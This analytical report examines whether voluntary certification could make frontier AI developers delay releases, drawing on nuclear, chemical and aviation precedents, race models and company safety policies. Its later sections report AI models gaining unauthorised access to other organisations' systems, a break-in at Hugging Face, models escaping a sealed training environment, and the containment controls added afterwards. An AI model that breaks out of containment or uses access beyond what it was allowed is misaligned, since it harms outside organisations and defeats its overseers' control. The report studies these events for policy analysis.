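The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American nuclear companies founded in 1979 after the accident at Three Mile Island. Every company that operates a US nuclear power plant belongs to it. Teams that include experienced staff from other companies visit each plant roughly every two years, watch the operators at work and rate the plant. The chief executives learn one another's ratings at a private meeting, which embarrasses those with the lowest ratings.

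A poor rating also costs money. The companies own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its policyholders to belong to INPO and considers their ratings when it sets premiums. All its members share the loss if a plant is badly damaged, so each company has a financial interest in how carefully the others run their plants.

INPO is backed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO had twice given the commission its own assessment of a plant by the time they wrote. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. This is the closest case here to the kind of restraint at issue with frontier AI, because a company had to stop running a plant it would otherwise have kept running. But INPO only supplied the information, and a government agency gave the order.

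Joseph Rees, who studied INPO in detail in the 1990s, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. He called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". His conclusion about INPO is well informed, but no comparison group supports it, because the whole American industry joined at about the same time. The government was also tightening its own rules after Three Mile Island, and owners had commercial reasons to make their plants more reliable. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger note in their working paper that this problem is typical of schemes in concentrated industries. If all the leading AI developers joined a certification scheme at the same time, researchers would have the same trouble measuring its effect.

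### Which conditions seem to matter

The cases differ in several ways at once:

| Scheme | Who suffers the harm | Can outsiders measure results? | Does expulsion cost much? | Is there a regulator behind it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care: pollution | Neighbours | Yes, from public emissions reports | Apparently not, and nobody had been expelled by 2000 | Yes, but several chemicals were unregulated | No improvement, and perhaps more pollution |
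| Responsible Care: accidents | Workers, the company and sometimes neighbours | Yes, from official accident records | As above | Yes | Probably fewer accidents in the early years |
| ISO 14001 | Neighbours | Yes, from regulators' records | Sometimes, if customers require it | Yes | Probably better legal compliance |
| ISO 9001 | Customers | Partly, from the quality of the goods | Often, if large customers require it | Usually not | Companies survived and grew, with slightly fewer injuries |
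| TRUSTe | Visitors to the site | Partly, by testing sites | Very little | Only against false claims | Certified sites were less trustworthy |
| SA8000 at Ali Enterprises | Workers | Hard between visits | Possibly, through lost orders | Yes, but local enforcement was weak | More than 250 deaths in one certified factory |
| INPO | The company and the public | Partly, though ratings are private | Yes, through insurance | Yes, with power to close plants | Probably safer plants, with no comparison group |

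The evidence is strongest on which schemes fail. A scheme whose members assess themselves and face no penalty is unlikely to cut pollution, and it may attract companies that want cover for a poor record. Both studies of Responsible Care's early years support this. Judging by TRUSTe, using an outside certifier doesn't solve the problem if its standards are low. There is also reasonable evidence, from the years after 2005, that certifying a management system doesn't by itself reduce harm to outsiders.

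Voluntary schemes probably work better when their members benefit from the improvement. The contrast between accidents and pollution is useful evidence because both results come from the same industry and scheme over the same years, so differences between industries can't explain it. But the contrast depends on an accident estimate that ranges from 0.66 to 2.99 per 100 plants, and Finger and Gamper-Rabindran developed their explanation after seeing the results.

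The idea that expulsion must seriously harm a member is closer to conjecture. No study here compares two otherwise similar schemes, only one of which could seriously harm members by expelling them. INPO has the insurance link, the regulator and expert inspectors, so we can't tell from its record which matters most, or whether it would work without one of them. King and Lenox offer only a hypothesis that a scheme needs penalties from well-informed outsiders. King takes a firmer view in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, arguing that effective schemes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and that they also need impartial checks on compliance. That fits most of the table, but the seven rows differ in so many ways that they could fit several other theories too.

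American chemical plants had a regulator throughout, so having one is clearly not enough. The nuclear case seems to differ because the commission could act on what INPO was inspecting. A chemical company that fell behind on its voluntary pollution targets had often broken no law, so an inspector had nothing to enforce.

Rees also pointed to two features of the nuclear industry that had little to do with INPO's design. There were few companies, and government regulation limited competition between them. An electricity company with a local monopoly could close a reactor for repairs without losing customers to a rival. Frontier AI also has few developers, but a business that uses one developer's model can often switch to another's within days.

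## When a developer will delay a release to be certified

A frontier developer that waits for a certificate gives its customers time to switch to a rival. It may still wait if the certificate is valuable enough, or if the extra testing might prevent an expensive failure. Five quantities matter to the commercial decision:

- V, the value of the certificate to the developer after it has paid for the audit
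- p, the amount by which waiting cuts the chance of a costly failure
- L, the developer's own loss if that failure happens
- d, the length of the delay in weeks
- c, the cost of each week's delay

The developer will wait only if:

V + pL > dc

### A coffee maker and a frontier model

The numbers below are invented. They compare a coffee-maker company with a frontier developer, first when a rival is about to release a similar model and then when no rival is close behind.

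| | Coffee maker | Frontier model, close rival | Frontier model, no close rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| V | $400,000 | $100 million | $100 million |
| pL | 2% × $10 million = $200,000 | 0.5% × $10 billion = $50 million | $50 million |
| V + pL | $600,000 | $150 million | $150 million |
| dc | 6 × $50,000 = $300,000 | 6 × $150 million = $900 million | 6 × $20 million = $120 million |
| Decision | Wait | Release | Wait |

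The coffee-maker company waits because several shops will order only a certified product. Without those orders, it would gain only $200,000 from waiting for certification, at a cost of $300,000, so it would ship at once.

The frontier developer has much more to lose from a failure, but if it had a close rival, it would wait at most a week for a certificate. If the nearest rival were a year behind, most customers would put up with a delay, so the developer would wait up to six weeks for the same certificate.

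A cost of $150 million a week is plausible for a leading developer. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue for the third quarter of 2026 at $16.8 billion, or about $1.3 billion a week. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) reports that more than 80% of the company's current revenue comes from models no more than six months old. A delay wouldn't cost Anthropic all of this revenue, since customers would go on paying for the previous model, but a long delay would be expensive for a company that earns so much from recent models.

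The calculation may overstate V. If the developer can release on 1 March and still get the same certificate in mid-April, it loses only six weeks of the certificate's value by not waiting. V counts in full only if customers refuse the uncertified model from the first day. The developer also estimates p and L itself, and a team that has just spent a year on a model is not a neutral judge of how likely the model is to fail.

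### Why harm to other people drops out

Suppose the frontier model's failure would also do $200 billion of damage to third parties. Waiting reduces the expected damage by 0.5% of that, or $1 billion, which is more than the $900 million cost of the delay. The developer still releases the model, because L covers only what the developer would lose, such as customers, refunds and lawsuits.

If H is the harm to others and the courts make the developer pay a share s of it, the condition becomes:

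V + p(L + sH) > dc

With these numbers, the developer waits only if it expects to pay more than 75% of the harm. Even strict courts would have difficulty ensuring that, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic concedes in its share prospectus that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may lack capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). For the worst disasters, then, neither the developer nor its insurers could pay the full amount.

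Managers may delay a release because they care about strangers, even if waiting loses money. Several frontier developers say they do care, but a certifier can't rely on that concern to make them wait.

### Two developers

How much a developer loses by delaying depends on what its rival does. Suppose two similar developers, A and B, each have a model ready and can either release it now or spend six weeks getting it certified. The table shows each developer's gain or loss compared with both releasing now. The numbers are again invented.

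| | B waits | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A +$60m, B +$60m | A −$750m, B +G |
| A releases | A +G, B −$750m | Both 0 |

A developer that waits alone gets $150 million in benefits but loses $900 million from the delay, for a net loss of $750 million. If both wait, neither loses customers to the other, and the delay costs each only $60 million in postponed sales. The certificate is worth less when both have one, say $70 million, but the lower risk of failure is still worth $50 million, so each has a net gain of $60 million.

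G is what a developer gains by releasing while its rival waits. If G is $40 million, A does better by waiting as long as B waits too. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each player will cooperate if it is sure the other will. If G is $500 million, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer does better by releasing whatever the other does. Both then release and gain nothing, although each would have gained $60 million if both had waited.

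G will be small if customers can easily switch back six weeks later, or if they refuse uncertified models. It will be large if an early lead lasts. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use its models to build better models, and that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If that is right, a six-week head start could be worth much more than the sales made in that time.

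Even when G is only $40 million, a small doubt about whether the other will wait is enough to make both developers release. If A thinks B will wait with probability q, waiting is worth 60q − 750(1 − q) and releasing is worth 40q, so waiting is better only if q is above 97%.

This can change if a developer can see its rival's release and respond quickly. Suppose G is $500 million for a six-week lead, but A would notice B's release at once and could release its own model within three days. B's lead shrinks from 42 days to three, and G falls to about $36 million, less than the $60 million B would get by waiting. A's loss if it waits and B releases also falls, to about $64 million. A will now wait if it thinks B is at least 73% likely to wait too.

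A can easily see B's public releases, but has a harder time knowing whether B is already using the new model internally to build the next one, or has quietly given it to a few large customers. A quick response also defeats the purpose of certification, because A can only match B's release in three days by releasing a model that nobody has finished testing.

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic will bring in outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but it treats the rest of its plan for pacing AI development as useless unless the whole industry takes part. A company in an assurance game would sensibly take this position, but so would one in a prisoner's dilemma that wanted to look cooperative and expected its rivals to refuse.

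A third developer can spoil an agreement between two. Li reported that the planned Standards Authority would leave Meta out at first. If so, its three founders could all be waiting for results while Meta released a competing model.

### What the theory of races adds

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built the best-known model of an AI race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety finishes first. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.6, its AI has a 60% chance of being safe and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves every team with nothing.

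The teams may also dislike losing to one another. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman call this enmity and write it as e. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely and 1 − e if a rival does. When e = 1, a rival's safe win is as bad for the team as a disaster.

When two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. A leader that is 0.2 ahead with e = 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. If e falls to 0.5, the leader chooses a level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls to 60%. The leader goes no higher because the follower could then cut its own precautions and overtake it.

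Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that the race becomes more dangerous with more enmity and, usually, with more teams. More surprisingly, they found that information about capabilities also increases the danger. Suppose each of two teams is equally likely to have any capability between 0 and 1, and enmity (e) is 1. If neither team knows even its own capability, both choose a safety level of 0.5. If they know both capabilities, the average lead is a third, so the leader's safety level averages a third and the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67%. A team that knows it is barely ahead will drop nearly all its precautions to stay ahead. A team that knows neither capability gains less from a small cut in safety, because the cut will change the result only if the race happens to be close.

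The disaster in this model hurts the team that causes it as much as anyone else. So developers might still race even if they had to bear all the harm they cause, if each would rather risk a disaster than see its rival win. But the model has only one race with one winner, whereas frontier developers release AI models every few months and several of them make money at the same time. A company that is behind this spring can catch up by autumn, which gives it less reason to gamble everything on one release.

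Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield are more hopeful in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019). They treat safety as a collective action problem, in which companies could all be better off taking more care but each has a reason to take less. They list five things that make cooperation more likely, and all five have a place in the two-developer example:

- High trust: A thinks that B is likely to wait, so q is high.
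- Shared upside: both gain more by waiting together than the $60 million assumed here.
- Low exposure: a developer that waits alone loses less than $750 million.
- Low advantage: G is small.
- Shared downside: both suffer if neither waits, for example because one company's accident turns the public against the whole industry.

A certifier could help most with trust, by confirming to A that B had submitted its model for testing and had not released it to customers in the meantime. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's result suggests that the certifier should keep B's scores from A during testing, since A might cut its own testing short if it learned that the race was close. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommend joint research and more outside oversight. A direct agreement between competitors on release dates might break antitrust law, so a common testing period set by an independent certifier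 would probably be legally safer.

### How funding events raise the cost of waiting

Developers need outside money to train and run their models. In *Anthropic files for its IPO*, Primack (2026) writes that the large AI companies need more investment because even their huge revenues aren't keeping pace with spending. An IPO (initial public offering) is a company's first sale of shares to the public.

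Anthropic has committed about $750 billion to computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Mowshowitz puts the total at roughly $800 billion. Some contracts require minimum payments no matter how little customers use the models. Anthropic told investors that missing certain payments could trigger defaults on other agreements, force it to repay debt early and endanger its access to computers.

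Anthropic owes these bills whether or not it releases a model, so they don't automatically make a delay more expensive. They would be a reason to hurry if the company might run out of cash, but it doesn't seem close to that. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before its listing and took in $3.9 billion more than it spent in the first half of 2026. A delay costing $900 million would use less than 1% of that reserve. Azhar thinks the open question is whether Anthropic can keep growing fast enough to pay for all the computing it has promised to buy. Repeated delays might decide that, though a single six-week delay is unlikely to.

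A share sale puts a price on investors' expectations on a particular day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October that it had filed a registration statement for its IPO. Trading began on 19 November, and the company raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. The shares rose as high as $114.99 that day, briefly valuing the company at more than $2 trillion. Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that they closed at just over $97.

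Suppose Anthropic had announced a six-week delay to an important model just before it set the price, and investors had paid 5% less as a result. It would have raised about $4.1 billion less for the same number of shares. If F is this one-time loss, the condition for waiting becomes:

V + pL > dc + F

In the frontier example, F alone would be 27 times the benefit of waiting. A developer could avoid the problem by moving the share sale instead of the release, but investors, banks and staff who want to sell their shares may object. F disappears once the sale is over, although a listed company that pays its staff in shares still has reason to worry about its share price. There is no public evidence that Anthropic changed a release date because of its IPO.

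OpenAI has not listed yet. It submitted a confidential draft filing in June without deciding when to go public, according to Wehner (2026), in *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out listing in 2026 and said that "given everything happening with safety" it would be an ill-advised moment, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. On 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027, according to Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*.

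Altman has stated his reason publicly, but his motives are harder to establish. Dina (2026) had reported in June, in *OpenAI may delay its IPO to 2027 to chase $1tn*, that he was holding out for a valuation of $1 trillion. Garfinkle accepted that the safety fears were valid, but wondered whether they were easier to talk about than present business concerns. Both reasons could be true. Postponing a listing is also very different from postponing a model, and OpenAI may feel more pressure to show progress as 2027 approaches.

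### How a listing could make a developer more careful

A company that sells shares to the public has to tell investors about its risks. Anthropic devoted more than 90 pages of its prospectus to them. Mills reports that it disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. It also said that its models' capabilities might improve faster than its ability to develop and check safety measures for them.

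False statements to investors can be expensive. Under the Securities Act of 1933, investors who lose money can sue a company over an important falsehood in its registration statement without proving that it meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated properly, which gives them a reason to want an independent check on the company's safety claims. In 2022, Boeing paid $200 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX airliner.

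But these laws mainly punish companies for hiding risks. A developer can obey them by describing a danger in detail, and still release the model. The warning may reduce L, since an investor who read it will struggle to claim they were deceived. Accident victims can't use the prospectus to recover their losses, because they didn't buy shares.

Some investors have a financial reason to care about those victims. A pension fund might own 1% of every listed company, including the frontier developer in the earlier example. If all $200 billion of damage fell on companies in its portfolio, waiting would reduce the fund's expected losses by $10 million. Its share of the developer's $900 million delay cost would be $9 million, and it would recover some of that through its shares in the rival, so the fund would want the developer to wait.

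An outside investor might not be able to insist that a developer delay a release for certification. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep largely running the company through a special class of shares, which would leave outside investors able to do little except complain or sell.

If investors would pay more for audited safety, a certificate could also raise the price at a share sale. An extra 1% on Anthropic's offering would have been worth $813 million, nearly enough to pay for the six-week delay in the example. Investors don't seem to have asked for a certificate. They bought the shares without one covering the catastrophic risks described in the prospectus, and bid the price up 17% on the first day. But one sale can't show what they would have paid for a certified company, since none was on offer.

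### OpenAI's shortened tests

Reports about OpenAI in 2024 and 2025 suggest how competition can affect testing when no certificate is at stake. The Washington Post, in *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe. Employees say it ‘failed’ its first test* (2024), reported that staff had squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week to meet a May 2024 launch date. The newspaper's sources said the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

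In April 2025, the Financial Times reported in *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time* that staff and outside testers were getting days to assess new models, down from months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities emerged only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. METR, which tested OpenAI's o3 model before its release that month, wrote that it had done so in a relatively short time.

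METR's statement is the firmest evidence, because the organisation described its own work under its own name. The other accounts of the timing come mostly from anonymous sources, although two newspapers reported similar problems nine months apart. The cause of the shorter tests is less certain. The Financial Times' sources blamed competition, and they were in a good position to know, but nobody has published a document showing that OpenAI decided to shorten a test because of a rival. Better tools could account for some of the change, and a new model that differs little from the last one may need less testing.

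The GPT-4 tester's account matters for p. If testers find the most dangerous capabilities in the second month, the first week of a delay adds very little safety, and a developer that can wait only a week may decide not to wait at all.

These reports may not describe OpenAI's current practice, since the company paused some of its frontier work over safety concerns in 2026. They also can't show whether certification would have helped, because no OpenAI contract depended on a safety certificate for GPT-4o, so V was zero.

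### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing could not sell an airliner without a certificate, so V was the value of the whole business. Competition could still affect how much examiners checked and how long they took.

Airbus announced a more fuel-efficient version of its A320 in December 2010. The following July, American Airlines, a long-standing Boeing customer, ordered 260 jets from Airbus and 200 from Boeing. Boeing's board approved the 737 MAX, an updated version of an existing aircraft, the next month. The larger engines changed how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS that could automatically push the nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered MCAS on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

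*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required pilots to train in a simulator before flying the MAX. The discount would have totaled $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. Boeing therefore had a reason to present the MAX's MCAS software as a minor change. It did not tell the FAA that in 2012 one of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic.

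The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees, whom the company still paid. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents reported undue pressure. These employees were in a similar position to the auditors in Gujarat whom the factories chose and paid, except that they also depended on the company for promotion.

In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the MCAS software. As a result, the FAA left it out of its report on pilot training, and airlines' manuals didn't mention it.

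The claim that competition with Airbus caused the failure is a reasonable inference. The House committee concluded that pressure to keep up with the A320 had led Boeing to put safety at risk, and it cited a countdown clock that managers had installed in a conference room. But Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise and correct an MCAS fault within seconds, an ordinary engineering mistake that a company with no rival could have made. In 2022, a jury acquitted the only Boeing pilot whom prosecutors had charged.

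Regulators around the world grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, after its second crash, and the FAA kept it grounded for 20 months. They could do this because certification was compulsory. A voluntary certifier could have withdrawn its mark, but airlines could have gone on flying the aircraft.

Boeing estimated in January 2020 that the 737 MAX crisis would cost it more than $18 billion. Extra testing that cut the chance of such a loss by one percentage point would have been worth up to $180 million. The managers who set the schedule may never have done that calculation, since they were not necessarily the people who knew how badly MCAS could fail.

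## What AI developers have done with voluntary commitments

No frontier developer has yet been subject to certification that could block a release. Under a review programme that President Trump created in June 2026, developers can choose to give national security agencies early access to their models with the strongest cyber capabilities. The agencies have no authority to approve or stop a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). The closest evidence is therefore how developers have treated other voluntary limits, such as promises to governments and safety policies they wrote themselves.

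Developers' record on voluntary commitments is useful evidence about certification because a developer that has promised to hold back a dangerous model faces the same rivals, customers and investors as one waiting for a certificate. The record is less useful for predicting the effect of enforcement. Developers mostly judge for themselves whether they have kept a promise, and they rarely lose a contract for breaking one, whereas a certifier would judge independently and could withdraw a certificate that customers required. A developer that neglected its promises might still comply with a certification standard, so a poor record on promises is only moderate evidence that certification would fail.

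### Scores on the 2023 commitments

Sixteen companies made eight commitments to the Biden White House. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple a year later. Among other things, they promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who reported flaws, and help people recognise AI-generated audio and images.

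The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) records that the companies intended to keep these commitments until regulations covered substantially the same issues. For the first seven companies, the promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful than any already released. A company could therefore release an untested model without breaking those promises if a more powerful model was already out.

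Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. Two of the researchers separately scored each company on what it had made public by the end of 2024. They agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

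The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI came first, meeting 25 of the 30 criteria (83.3%), followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 76.7% and Microsoft with 73.3%. Meta and Amazon scored 66.7%, Nvidia 50% and Apple 13.3%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4% and the other ten companies 40.7%. As with Responsible Care, it is hard to know whether membership improved a company's conduct or whether companies that already did more of this work were more likely to join.

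Companies scored highest on watermarking and other ways of tracing AI-generated content, averaging 92.2%. This average is inflated because companies that made no audio or images got the points automatically. The eight companies that did make them averaged 83.9%, still higher than the average for any other commitment.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which a thief could copy and run without the developer's safeguards. Wang and colleagues give the average score as 17% in their summary and 22.9% in their results. The lower figure is probably right, because the average could be at most 20.8%. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero and none of the other five met all three criteria, so at most 10 of a possible 48 were met.

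The low score is some evidence against the idea that developers will protect their weights because theft would hurt them, but a company may have good security and prefer not to describe it to potential thieves. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the 34.4% average on rewarding outsiders who report flaws, since a reward scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which Wang and colleagues attribute to market forces. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models. This difference fits the argument that companies readily supply information that helps them sell, but it could also arise because the other work is hard to document.

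The scores measure public evidence, and most of the commitments did not require companies to publish any. Some promises were also too vague to judge with confidence. For example, the companies had committed "generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and Wang and colleagues had to decide for themselves what would count. The scores also don't show what companies would have done without the commitments, and none of the 30 questions covers whether a company delayed or withheld a model.

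### The Seoul commitments

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies agreed to the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, which came closer to limiting releases. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, and to set thresholds in it beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable. If a company could not keep the risks below its thresholds, it would "not … develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies joined later.

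Each company sets its own thresholds and decides whether a model has crossed them. One developer might treat a model as intolerable if it helped a trained biologist make a pathogen, while another might do so only if it helped a complete beginner. Both could keep the Seoul promise and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

Most of the leading developers published a safety framework. In its 2025 survey, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR counted twelve companies with frameworks. xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, missed its own May deadline for a final version, and finished it in August.

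The Seoul commitments also set up no body to hear complaints. In August 2025, TIME reported that 60 British parliamentarians had accused Google DeepMind of breaking its commitments by making Gemini 2.5 Pro available before publishing details of its safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring them. Under a certification scheme, the certifier would have had to decide whether that was true.

### How Anthropic rewrote its limit

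Anthropic had adopted a limit of this kind before Seoul. In the first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, from September 2023, it promised to pause training if its models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. But it said it "could envisage a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

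The October 2024 version broadened the exception so that an ordinary competitor could trigger it, not only a rogue state. Anthropic wrote that "we might decide to lower the Required Safeguards" if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that seriously endangered the world. Anthropic reasoned that its own model would then add little to the total risk. It promised to acknowledge the danger publicly and press the US government to regulate.

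Anthropic's policy affected a release in May 2025. The company could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, would give significant help to someone making a biological or chemical weapon, so it released the model with stricter safeguards, including filters that block dangerous answers and better protection for the model's weights. About a week earlier, however, Anthropic had narrowed the policy's security requirement so that the company no longer had to be able to stop theft by employees with access to the systems that process the weights. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, criticised Anthropic for making the change just before the requirement took effect.

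In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the promise to pause with a weaker one in version 3.0 of the policy. TIME reported that the company would delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead in the AI race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. If they believed Anthropic was level with OpenAI, the situation would not meet this condition, however dangerous both companies' models were. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told the magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

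Version 3.0 also introduced the regular risk reports that METR has since reviewed. Outsiders therefore learn more about Anthropic's models than they did in 2023, but the company has given up its clearest promise to stop.

### OpenAI's clause about competitors

In December 2023, OpenAI published the first version of its *Preparedness Framework*, which rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI said it would release a model only if its risk was medium or below after safeguards, and would stop developing a model whose risk remained critical.

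OpenAI replaced these rules in April 2025 with two levels of dangerous capability, high and critical, each requiring sufficient safeguards. It also stopped tracking persuasion as a main risk category. When it announced the change, OpenAI wrote that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements".

OpenAI set conditions on this clause. It would first have to confirm that the risk had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. OpenAI doesn't seem to have announced any adjustment under the clause.

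These conditions still allow OpenAI to lower its safeguards substantially. Suppose safeguards were scored from 0 to 100, and OpenAI required 80 while a rival released a similar model with 30. If OpenAI judged that the total risk would hardly change, it could lower its requirement to 35 and still be more protective than the rival.

A reasonable argument for such clauses is that if criminals can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding a similar model protects few people, and the more careful company loses customers to the less careful one. In the assurance game described earlier, a sensible developer would likewise promise to wait only if its rival also waited.

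The company that wants to release a model decides whether its rival's safeguards are comparable, usually without access to the rival's systems. An independent certifier could at least test both models in the same way. Ordinary product standards have no clause about competitors, so a coffee maker that overheats fails its test even if every other coffee maker overheats too.

### OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's restricted model

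The best evidence that a developer will stop voluntarily comes from OpenAI. On 18 August 2026, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a kind of training in which a model learns from rewards for good results. Axios reported the pause in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. The most likely cause is the break-in at Hugging Face that OpenAI's models carried out a month earlier.

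OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reported that OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model on 28 September over safety concerns. The article doesn't connect the halted rollout with the training pause, but the dates overlap. On 29 September, Sam Altman told CNBC that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model".

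OpenAI changed its practices both before and after resuming. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and uses its strongest models to keep testing the barriers that contain them. A central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. It also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. These changes may matter more than the eleven-day pause because they also apply to later models.

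Other parts of OpenAI's business continued during the pause. On 29 September, the company launched a range of products that included a new personal assistant, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. While Altman was presenting the products, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that report is right, OpenAI slowed down only after its staff's warnings had come true.

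No outside standard seems to have played a part in either pause. OpenAI decided what to stop and when to start again, and its agreements with outside assessors came only in November. By the end of September, it was under pressure from public anger and a class action over the Hugging Face break-in, as Duball describes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Nobody outside the company can say how much each of these pressures contributed, or whether OpenAI would have paused just to repair its test environment.

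In April 2026 Anthropic also held back Mythos, a model that is unusually good at finding software vulnerabilities, by giving access to only a small group of partners. The group included large technology companies and banks, and Anthropic added another 150 organisations at the start of June, according to Fortune (2026). Restricting access probably costs less than postponing a model altogether, because some large customers can still use it. But Anthropic gave up sales to everyone else, and no certifier had asked it to.

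### What the White House accord commits companies to

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies signed a document that Trump published as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is less than 400 words long, according to AFP's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026).

The idea for the pledge came from Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who discussed it with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner for China's president the week before (Gold, 2026, *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*). Zuckerberg then circulated a draft, and Jensen Huang of Nvidia helped gather support (Stan, 2026, *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Administration officials helped shape the text, but the companies signed rules that one of them had largely written.

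Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, gives the fullest account of the four commitments. Each company that trains and deploys frontier models should have:

- Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, covering cyber, biological and chemical risks, and that prevent it from hacking other systems.
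- An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
- An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and makes sure the company fixes the problems.

The accord covers more of a developer's work than a product certificate does, because it applies to training as well as deployment. An auditor could examine the sealed environment from which OpenAI's models escaped in July, while neither UL 3115 nor AIUC-1 would cover that environment. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, which overlaps with the work of the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

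Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI. Zuckerberg and Huang signed for Meta and Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign, although Satya Nadella and Jeff Bezos attended the lunch. Microsoft's absence matters because it develops its own models and owns stakes in both OpenAI and Anthropic. It has since asked for stricter rules than the accord contains. In *AI Safety Can't Wait*, published in December 2026, Microsoft called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release.

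A company that breaks the accord faces no stated penalty. Trump called the document "morally binding", and its final paragraph suggests that it may make sense to turn the four steps into law over time. Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026) points out that the accord names no auditors. The accord also had no deadlines originally.

### The December deadlines

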